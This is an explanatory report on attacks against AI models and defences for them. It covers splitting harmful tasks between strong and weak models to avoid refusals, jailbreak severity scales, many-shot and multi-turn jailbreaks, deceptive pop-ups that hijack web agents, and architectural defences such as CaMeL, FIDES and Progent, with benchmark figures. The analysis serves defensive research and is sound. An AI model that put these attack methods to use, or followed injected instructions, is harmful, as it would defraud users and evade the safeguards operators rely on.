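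This argument depends on whether Grok is "adequate", which FAR.AI's tests only partly address. Timm and colleagues checked that an answer was relevant, specific and usable in form, but not that it was correct, so confident but wrong instructions could pass. An attacker might waste months on the errors unless they had the expertise to recognise them, in which case they would need less help from a model. The researchers reply that any universal jailbreak in such dangerous subjects is a reason to improve the safeguards. That is a fair argument for fixing Grok, but it doesn't establish that Grok can replace a stronger model in a real attack.

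Attackers may also have cheaper options than the four commercial models. To write the test's marking criteria, Timm and colleagues collected ten answers to each of the 360 harmful requests from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, and discarded those that didn't comply well enough. An open-weight model was therefore already giving the kind of answer that the test counted as harmful. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and the owner of an open-weight model can't block an account or add a filter once someone has a copy.

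OpenAI relies on weaker models being less dangerous. Its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but they also block some legitimate work. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, therefore let users easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This is sensible if the weaker model can help with legitimate debugging but not with a serious attack. That condition will become harder to meet as cheap models improve, because the difficulty of a given attack stays roughly the same. F5 says the capability gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing, with no matching improvement in security.

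### Dividing a task between models

Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can use a well-protected model without breaking its safeguards. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easier part that is plainly malicious. A strong model will do the difficult part, and a weak model with few restrictions may be able to do the malicious part.

The researchers described the attacker as a procedure that makes one request at a time. At each turn, it chooses a model and a prompt based on the task and all the answers so far. It wins if any answer meets a fixed test for the harmful result, and loses if it runs out of turns. In some experiments, a person decided how to divide the task. In others, the weak model generated related but harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original task.

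In one experiment with 300 cases, the task was to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model in the table, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused.

| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
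| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The researchers also gave both parts of the task to the same model. Llama 2 70B still succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so most of the gain came from having a second model and not from dividing the work. The gain was most striking for Llama 2 70B, while for Mixtral it was small enough that chance could explain it. Combinations of models also did better than single models at producing hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images.

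These figures come from models that are now long out of date. Another language model, GPT-4, judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, and a language model had also written the tasks. Success generally rose when the researchers used stronger models, and they expected the problem to grow. For simple programs like these, though, a current open-weight model may well be able to do both parts alone. In that case, dividing the work would be worthwhile only for harder tasks.

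Better refusals don't stop combination attacks, because the strong model receives nothing it should refuse. Companies have since begun to look beyond single requests. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across a user's conversations, and Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the conversation history. These measures can catch someone who asks one provider for all the innocent parts. They are much weaker when the attacker spreads the parts over several providers, because each company sees only the requests sent to it and cannot see what the attacker does on a private computer.

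### What known offenders do

OpenAI's public reports on accounts it has banned give some idea of how real attackers use several models. In October 2025, the company described groups that used ChatGPT alongside other AI tools. A Russian influence operation, for example, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. This is evidence that the operation used several models in one project, but not that it did so to evade defences, since many advertising agencies also write a script with one tool and make the video with another.

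A case in the February 2026 report comes closer to substitution. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned with material suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The operators could have relied on another model, their own staff or both.

Such reports can't show how often attackers switch models. OpenAI can study the accounts of people who keep using its products, but someone who leaves for good after one refusal looks much like any other lapsed user. A low count of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely switch.

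### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Within days, the US government suspended access, reportedly because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic later restored access worldwide. Such a suspension protects the public if attackers can't get the same capabilities from another available model. Otherwise, it mainly inconveniences honest users and sends attackers to a competitor.

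Anthropic built this distinction into the restored model's safeguards. It aims to block Claude Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can find a flaw, the company thinks it is better to let defenders use Fable to find and fix it too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since blocking less would leave more of its product available. It also chose to block too much rather than too little, with a wider safety margin than for its earlier models.

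The evidence on whether competitors could match the model is indirect. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had matched Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, in the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks. The simulations had no active defenders, and a similar score doesn't mean two models find the same flaws. Testers would have to compare the jailbroken model with the alternatives on the same task to settle the question for a particular jailbreak.

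In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks that starts from this comparison. An assessor scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

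The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own draft in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* describes the draft's purpose as a common way to measure how serious such jailbreaks are. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft has four very similar scores, each from 0 to 3. The gain over existing tools matters most and limits how high or low the final rating can go. Help flooding a website with traffic, for example, may score zero, because attackers can already buy that service or ask a model with fewer safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

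Measuring the gain helps a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, and keeps it from treating the rediscovery of a famous flaw as an emergency. But the result depends on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose jailbreaks of two companies' models each allow the same attack, and nothing else does. If assessors count each jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero, because the other already allows the attack. Neither company then has an urgent reason to act, although fixing both models would stop the attack. Assessors could avoid this by leaving out other jailbreaks that developers can still fix, while counting open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

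The Forum says that companies should still respond to a rating of zero under their ordinary policies, and Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level when several jailbreaks are worse in combination. Neither provision covers the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues tested, because the strong model in those attacks never breaks its rules, which leaves no jailbreak to rate.

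## Whether more complex models are easier to attack

An AI system can become more complex when its model has more parameters and training, accepts longer texts, images or sound, or connects to tools, stored notes and other models. These changes affect security differently. A larger model can be harder to fool, but giving it a browser and a mailbox lets far more people send it malicious input.

### More parameters and more training

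*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested how size affects resistance to attack in two families of open-weight models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their developers trained them all in much the same way on the same public data, so differences between them mostly reflect size. The Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are more capable, but less is known about their training.

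The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its final layer with one that outputs one of two labels, then training the model on 20,000 examples. The six tasks included spotting spam, telling positive from negative film reviews, and checking whether two passwords matched. A seventh test measured how often attacks made the chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful requests they had first refused.

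Each attack added a short string to the text. The simplest tried random strings until one worked. A stronger one, GCG, used the model's gradients to improve a 10-token string step by step, separately for each text. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Texts that the model already misclassified didn't count, so a small model's ordinary mistakes could not inflate the attack success rate.

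Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Among the chat versions of Qwen2.5, larger models did resist attacks better. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training and the classifiers had not.

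The researchers then used adversarial training on the classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled texts and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total, because each round used more.

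To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line, which means that

attack computation = *c* × (defence computation)^*s*

Here *s* is the slope of the line, and *c* depends on the model. If *s* were 1, doubling the defender's computation would force the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides increase their computation by the same factor. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

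Larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from models that are small by current standards. The slope describes how each side's compute grows, not which side uses more in total. In this experiment the attacker had to run a new search for each text, while the defender's training protected the model on all of them.

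Larger models also coped better with an attack slightly different from the one in their training. The researchers had trained the spam classifiers on strings placed at the end of an email. When they moved the string to 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted reliably when the string was at the beginning.

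### From classifiers to agents

These results apply most directly to filters, many of which are classifiers, and less directly to agents. A spam filter chooses between two answers, only one of which is correct, while an agent chooses among many actions over many steps. Whether an agent's action is harmful can also depend on context, as when sending a file is harmful or not depending on who asked for it.

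The attacks were also much narrower than a real prompt injection. Someone who writes a whole email can invent a reason for a request or present it as part of the user's task. A more capable model may detect the deception better, but it can also carry out more complicated instructions. A weak agent may look secure only because it can't complete the attacker's task. Howe and colleagues avoided a similar error by leaving out texts that the classifier already misread. A fair test of agents would need to check that each one could perform the harmful action if its own user asked.

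It also matters how capable the attacker's model is, since language models now write many of the attacks. In the tests of MetaSecAlign described earlier, the stronger attacking model succeeded far more often, even though it faced the larger version of the target. The tests differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from them how quickly success rises with the gap in capability between attacker and target. But a model that resists attacks now may fail against stronger attacking models next year, particularly if nobody updates it.

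Developers can also use stronger attackers to improve their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it because its existing methods of finding weaknesses could not keep pace with its models' growing abilities. A developer has its newest model before outsiders do, which may give it a head start on attackers.

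### Longer inputs

Many-shot jailbreaking, published by Anthropic researchers in 2024, exploited the growing amount of text that models could read at once. The attacker fills a long input with examples of an assistant behaving badly, and the model continues the pattern. Howe and colleagues note that this jailbroke leading models at the time, that longer inputs succeeded more often, and that attacks of this kind often worked better on larger models.

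It was unclear whether the number of examples caused this or whether models built for long inputs were more vulnerable in general. A tester could find out by keeping the length constant and replacing some of the bad examples with harmless text. The original success rates were measured on models that developers have long since replaced, so they are a poor guide to current risk. But attackers still use long inputs. According to the news site iAfrica, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI security company Gray Swan, warned in December 2026 that attackers were using long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

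Long conversations can also make models easier to attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared attacks made in one message with attacks spread over several, using 15 commercial models. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* adds that the rate fell on three Amazon models, including from 64.9% to 30.9% on Nova Micro. Many of these attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to the prompt injection mentioned in the headline.

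Part of the increase comes from having more tries. Attackers sent an average of 4.8 messages per conversation. If each message to GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, about 12% of conversations would succeed, roughly half the observed rate. The rest may come from attackers adapting to the model's replies, or from differences between the two sets of attacks. Nova Micro's lower rate in conversations suggests that the sets did differ, because extra tries alone can't make an attack less likely to work.

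### Images and web pages

Gradient attacks work better on pixels than on words, so images give attackers an advantage that they lack with text. Images can also carry instructions that people don't notice. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that used faint text in screenshots, and others whose text appeared only after software shrank the image. Sound has similar weaknesses, and researchers have found adversarial examples for speech recognition.

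Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, published in November 2026, uses pop-ups that a person can easily read. Each pop-up covers part of an ordinary website and prompts the agent to prove it is human, sign in or grant a permission. Its button leads to a destination the attacker controls, which appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

The researchers made 180 pages by combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals, which were to get the agent to download a file, enter text on a fake sign-in page or approve a permission. They tested two kinds of agent on each page, giving 360 cases. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot and choose where to click. Browser-use agents also receive a list of the buttons and fields on the page, with their labels. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent completed the harmful action, not if it just visited the attacker's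 page. If the defence could raise an alarm, the agent had to complete the action before the alarm.

The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but could not see its parameters. For each page, a language model rewrote the pop-up and adjusted its appearance over at most ten rounds, using the defence's responses to the previous version. The user's task and the attacker's goal stayed the same.

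Zhang and colleagues tested three types of defence:

- detectors that look for malicious content on the page
- guards that check whether the agent's next action fits the user's task
- added instructions or examples that teach the agent to ignore injections

The attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across ten defensive set-ups for computer-use agents, and 91.99% across eleven for browser-use agents. If each set-up counts equally, even the best one let through at least 18.7% of attacks on computer-use agents and 11.9% on browser-use agents. A set-up could have done that well only if all the others in its group had failed every time. Some successful pages also worked on other agents without further changes.

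A defence that judges these pop-ups from a screenshot can't always tell them from genuine sign-in buttons, which can look exactly the same. Blocking every such button would stop the attack but leave the agent unable to use many websites. However, the attacker gets ten rounds of feedback, which is more than most outsiders would get. The benchmark doesn't compare agents that see images with agents that don't, so it shows that visual attacks work but not how much risk the images add.

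### Tools, memory and other models

Connections add risk even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose that an office assistant reads email and shared files, and that it can send messages, edit documents and pay invoices. Text from either source could trigger any of the three tools, so an attacker has six possible routes:

2 sources × 3 tools = 6 routes

The company now lets the assistant read web pages to check suppliers' prices. This adds no new tool, but it increases the number of routes to nine. Anyone who can put text on a page the assistant visits might be able to trigger a payment. A fourth tool, such as one for changing passwords, would bring the total to twelve, because all three sources could reach it.

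Memory can connect a source to a tool even if the two were never in use at the same time. An assistant might read a hostile page while it has no access to payments, save part of the text in its notes, and reread the notes a week later while paying an invoice. A second model also adds routes from sources to tools. If the assistant passes summaries to another agent with four tools of its own, each of the three sources can reach those four tools, which adds another twelve routes. The second agent may also have less reason to distrust the summaries, because they come from another agent rather than an unknown website.

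The number of routes measures exposure, not the chance of a breach. A folder that only two trusted employees can edit adds much less risk than an open mailbox, and a weather tool can do little harm. Still, a company that looks only at the new source may miss that it makes existing tools riskier.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol suggest that indirect attacks, which arrive through outside material, are harder to defend against than direct ones. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in the company's tests but 97.13% of indirect ones. If these are rates per attempt, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The gap could also reflect stronger attacks in the indirect test.

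### Newer models in recent tests

Several recent tests found that the newest models were the hardest to hijack, which suggests that complexity doesn't make models steadily easier to attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened to the public in December 2026, compares models on 17 benchmarks, using private test items so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica gives the tracker's best and worst results for prompt injection, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds one for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark, published in the summer, that used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, including coding and using graphical programs.

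| Test | Model | Attack success rate within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

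Results from the two dates may not be comparable, because Gray Swan calls its current injection test version 2.0. Within the summer test, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded more often, at rates as high as 92%.

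If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. A low success rate within 15 attacks therefore doesn't show whether another 15 would break the remaining scenarios or whether those scenarios would withstand attacks indefinitely.

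Gray Swan takes the attacks for its tests from public competitions, where people adapt their attacks to the models they face. Replaying those attacks against a new model is still closer to a static test, and live contests are harder. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that participants in the contest NIST described, where every model failed at least once, also had to avoid alerting the user. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron again came last, though these competitions collect jailbreaks as well as injections.

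Security vendors report much worse results in simulated office work. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim conflicts with the tracker's 2.5% success rate, which means some of Gray Swan's attacks succeeded too. Both vendors have a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but their tests are a reminder that a 2% success rate applies only to a particular set of tasks and attacks.

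Developers' own reports are hard to compare for the same reason. VentureBeat compared the published safety documents of four developers and found that they measured injection differently. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with an outside benchmark, an attack tool and 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of GPT-5.5's connections to other services.

### Size, training or filters

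Size probably explains little of the variation in attack success rates among leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both among the most capable models of mid-2026, yet attacks succeeded ten times as often against one as against the other. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot plot the tracker's results against size the way Howe and colleagues did with Pythia.

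Training explains a model's vulnerability better than size does. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered attackers' success rates at every model size, and robustness rose steadily with size only in models that had received safety training. Companies also differ in what they train for. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a jailbreak cost at least 50 times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the newer Gemini 4 models lead the tracker on resistance to injection. Google may have improved its training between the two generations, or put more effort into preventing injection than jailbreaks.

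Filters also account for some of the difference. In a browser test reported by The Space Lab, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards. Anthropic then added probes that check what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. With only 129 scenarios, the true share that attackers could break might still be as high as about 2.3%.

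The tracker may put open-weight models at a disadvantage, because a tester who uses a closed model through its developer's service also tests any filters running there, while a downloaded model comes without them. The comparison is still fair for a company that plans to run the downloaded model as it is. Kolter argues that such a company needs to know how safe the model is by default.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. SC Media reports that 88.3% of Cisco's multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded with its reasoning mode off, and 43.5% with it on. In reasoning mode, the model works through a problem before answering. The extra computation made the attacks less successful here, but customers may turn the mode off to get faster or cheaper answers. A published success rate is therefore a poor guide to a product's security unless the tester used the settings and filters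 that the product uses.

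## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

Even the models that resisted injection best in those tests followed some hostile instructions. A company that lets a model make payments therefore needs limits that hold even when an attack succeeds. Several designs published since 2025 put these limits in ordinary software between the model and its tools. The model proposes a tool call, and the software either runs or blocks it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) prefers this to adding more AI, because if a detector catches 99% of attacks, attackers can look for the other 1%.

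### One invoice through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that a paper supplier emailed this morning. The payment goes through five steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
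2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the planning model can't see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and the account number in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Both values came from an email, so both count as untrusted, as does anything calculated from them.
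5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

The email might also contain an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the planning model never reads the instruction. The reading model may well try to obey it, but has no tool for forwarding mail. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value that model returns.

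A changed value can still be costly, because the injected text might make the reading model return the attacker's account number, and the program would then pay the wrong person. CaMeL's designers pointed out this gap in Willison's original design, giving the example of an attacker who changes the email address to which an assistant will send a document. The tags close the gap if the policy allows payments only to accounts the user has already approved.

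CaMeL doesn't stop a false figure in the invoice itself. If the company ordered $4,800 of paper and the invoice is for $5,800, the email needs no hidden instruction. The reading model correctly extracts $5,800, and the tag correctly records that the figure came from the email, where the user told the assistant to look. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter policy that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That would block the inflated invoice, but also every honest one. A more useful policy might compare the amount with the purchase order in the company's own records. CaMeL can enforce this check, but only if someone thinks to include it in the policy.

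*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other gaps in the design. The design doesn't protect text that people read, so a hostile email can still produce a misleading summary. Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. For example, if an agent sends a public message only when an account balance is above a certain level, anyone who sees the message learns something about the balance, even though the agent never sent the figure. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

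CaMeL is much more precise than a sandbox, which limits an agent's permissions as a whole. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can allow one email and refuse the next, depending on where the contents and the recipient's address came from.

### Labels, permissions and the Rule of Two

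CaMeL's planning model writes its program before the assistant has read anything. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one step at a time and see results from trusted sources. It labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

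FIDES stores untrusted text under a name, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. The software enforces two main rules. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, cannot go ahead if it depends on untrusted data, and information can go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for particular values, for instance by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the address.

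Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what is in an email. FIDES can have a model that has no tools answer a restricted question, such as whether the email contains an invoice. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but a yes or no carries only one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction. If the planner instead has the model choose from eight actions, the answer carries three bits, and a successful attacker could pick any of the eight.

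*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tool calls themselves. For the invoice, a language model would first write a rule that lets the agent search for the supplier's email and do nothing else. Once the agent has read the email, the model proposes another rule that allows a payment. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then compares the tool calls permitted before and after the change. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. So even if an injection fools the model that writes the rules, it can't add permissions without approval.

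Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL or FIDES because it can sit between the agent and its tools without changes to either. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that it checks the values in a tool call, not where they came from. If a user approves a payment to an account given in an email, Progent has no record that a stranger supplied the account number.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designing products and needs no special software. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

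- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The invoice assistant has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. The company using it could remove the first property by accepting mail only from known suppliers, though this fails if someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox. It could restrict the third by requiring a person to confirm each payment. The rule resembles the three conditions for data theft that Willison described when discussing EchoLeak, but it also covers actions such as payments and deletions. Because the rule applies to each session separately, a developer would need to treat notes saved in an earlier session as untrusted input.

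CaMeL, Progent and Meta's rule can all refer a decision to a person. FIDES instead blocks a call that breaks its rules and notifies the planner, which can continue with the rest of the task. Human approval helps against a payment the user never requested, but it is much weaker against the inflated invoice, because the confirmation prompt shows the same $5,800 as the email. The user will catch the error only by checking the amount against another source.

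### What the restrictions cost

AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks used in many of the earlier tests, measures how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using one of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attacks. They counted 152 injected tasks carried out by an ordinary agent and none by FIDES with its rules switched on.

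AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES. The researchers rejected them because the benchmark sometimes counts a blocked action, or a harmless message that the rules permit, as a success. They also had an advantage in choosing the labels, because they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the attacks its own systems will face. If it forgets to mark a field that outsiders can edit as untrusted, the rules may let an attack through.

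The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The middle column gives the results for an ordinary agent, which reads everything directly, after Costa and colleagues added the rules to it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
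| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

So complete protection against this attack reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by about 34 percentage points. Hiding untrusted text from the planner lets the system complete some of the tasks it would fail under the rules alone, but not in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o struggled to use the stored values.

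Some of the task performance lost to these defences should return as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it acts, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. CaMeL shows a similar pattern. It scored 53.6% with GPT-4o, but Narisetty and colleagues give its published score with the later model o3 as 77%, compared with 84% without the defence.

The rest of the drop in completed tasks comes from the rules. Many banking tasks have the agent open a file and follow what it says, as when paying a bill. Reading an untrusted file makes the agent's later decisions untrusted too, so FIDES blocks the payment, as its designers intended. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. A better model won't help much with these tasks if the data is untrusted.

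Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduces an agent's usefulness less. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The agent probably stays more useful because Progent can add permissions during a task. In this test, the researchers approved every addition automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

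### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from static tests, and the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues left out agents with a fixed plan. Narisetty and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap by attacking Progent.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. In their adaptive attack, they described the harmful action as a routine step that already had permission, hoping the model would add it to the rules. They tried it on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications and repeated the whole test three times.

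| | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success rate, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success rate, email and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

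Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but that attack was probably weak. It did worse on average than the static one, perhaps because the polite wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers wrote one template by hand, whereas the searches that broke the filters revised each attack many times. The email and file tasks don't test the defence, since no attack worked on them even without it. The three runs gave similar results, which shows that the finding is repeatable on these tasks but not that it would hold on others.

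Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with the idea that enforcement outside the model is harder to defeat, but doesn't establish it. The work is not peer-reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this type. They also found much greater drawbacks than Progent's designers had. The agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, though a stronger model might have written better rules. Next, they most want to see a test of an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take. An inflated invoice from an approved supplier is a simple example.

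Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simpler defence that they call a firewall. Before a tool call, a language model called the Minimizer removes private details that the task doesn't need. After the call, another, the Sanitizer, rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table gives AgentDojo scores with GPT-4o. The CaMeL figures are the published ones because the researchers could not fully reproduce them.

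| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

On these figures, the Sanitizer is as secure as CaMeL and much more useful. But its zero depends on a language model recognising every attack, so the researchers attacked it again in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed:

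1. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded.
2. Seven new templates disguised the injection as trustworthy background data, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the Sanitizer to remove. These succeeded in 12.5% of cases.
3. A language model that knew about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from each failure. This broke another 17.5%, for a total of 30%.

CaMeL did not go through these stages. Its protection against an added step, such as forwarding the mailbox, doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so better wording alone shouldn't defeat it. A score of 0% on AgentDojo doesn't show whether a product has this kind of security or the Sanitizer's, so buyers need to know how the product achieved its score.

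Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent can complete the task, even if it resists the attack. In another task, an agent that sends the right message is marked as failing if it then sends an extra one. Correcting these faults raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. The uncorrected scores therefore overstate how much attacks disrupt ordinary work.

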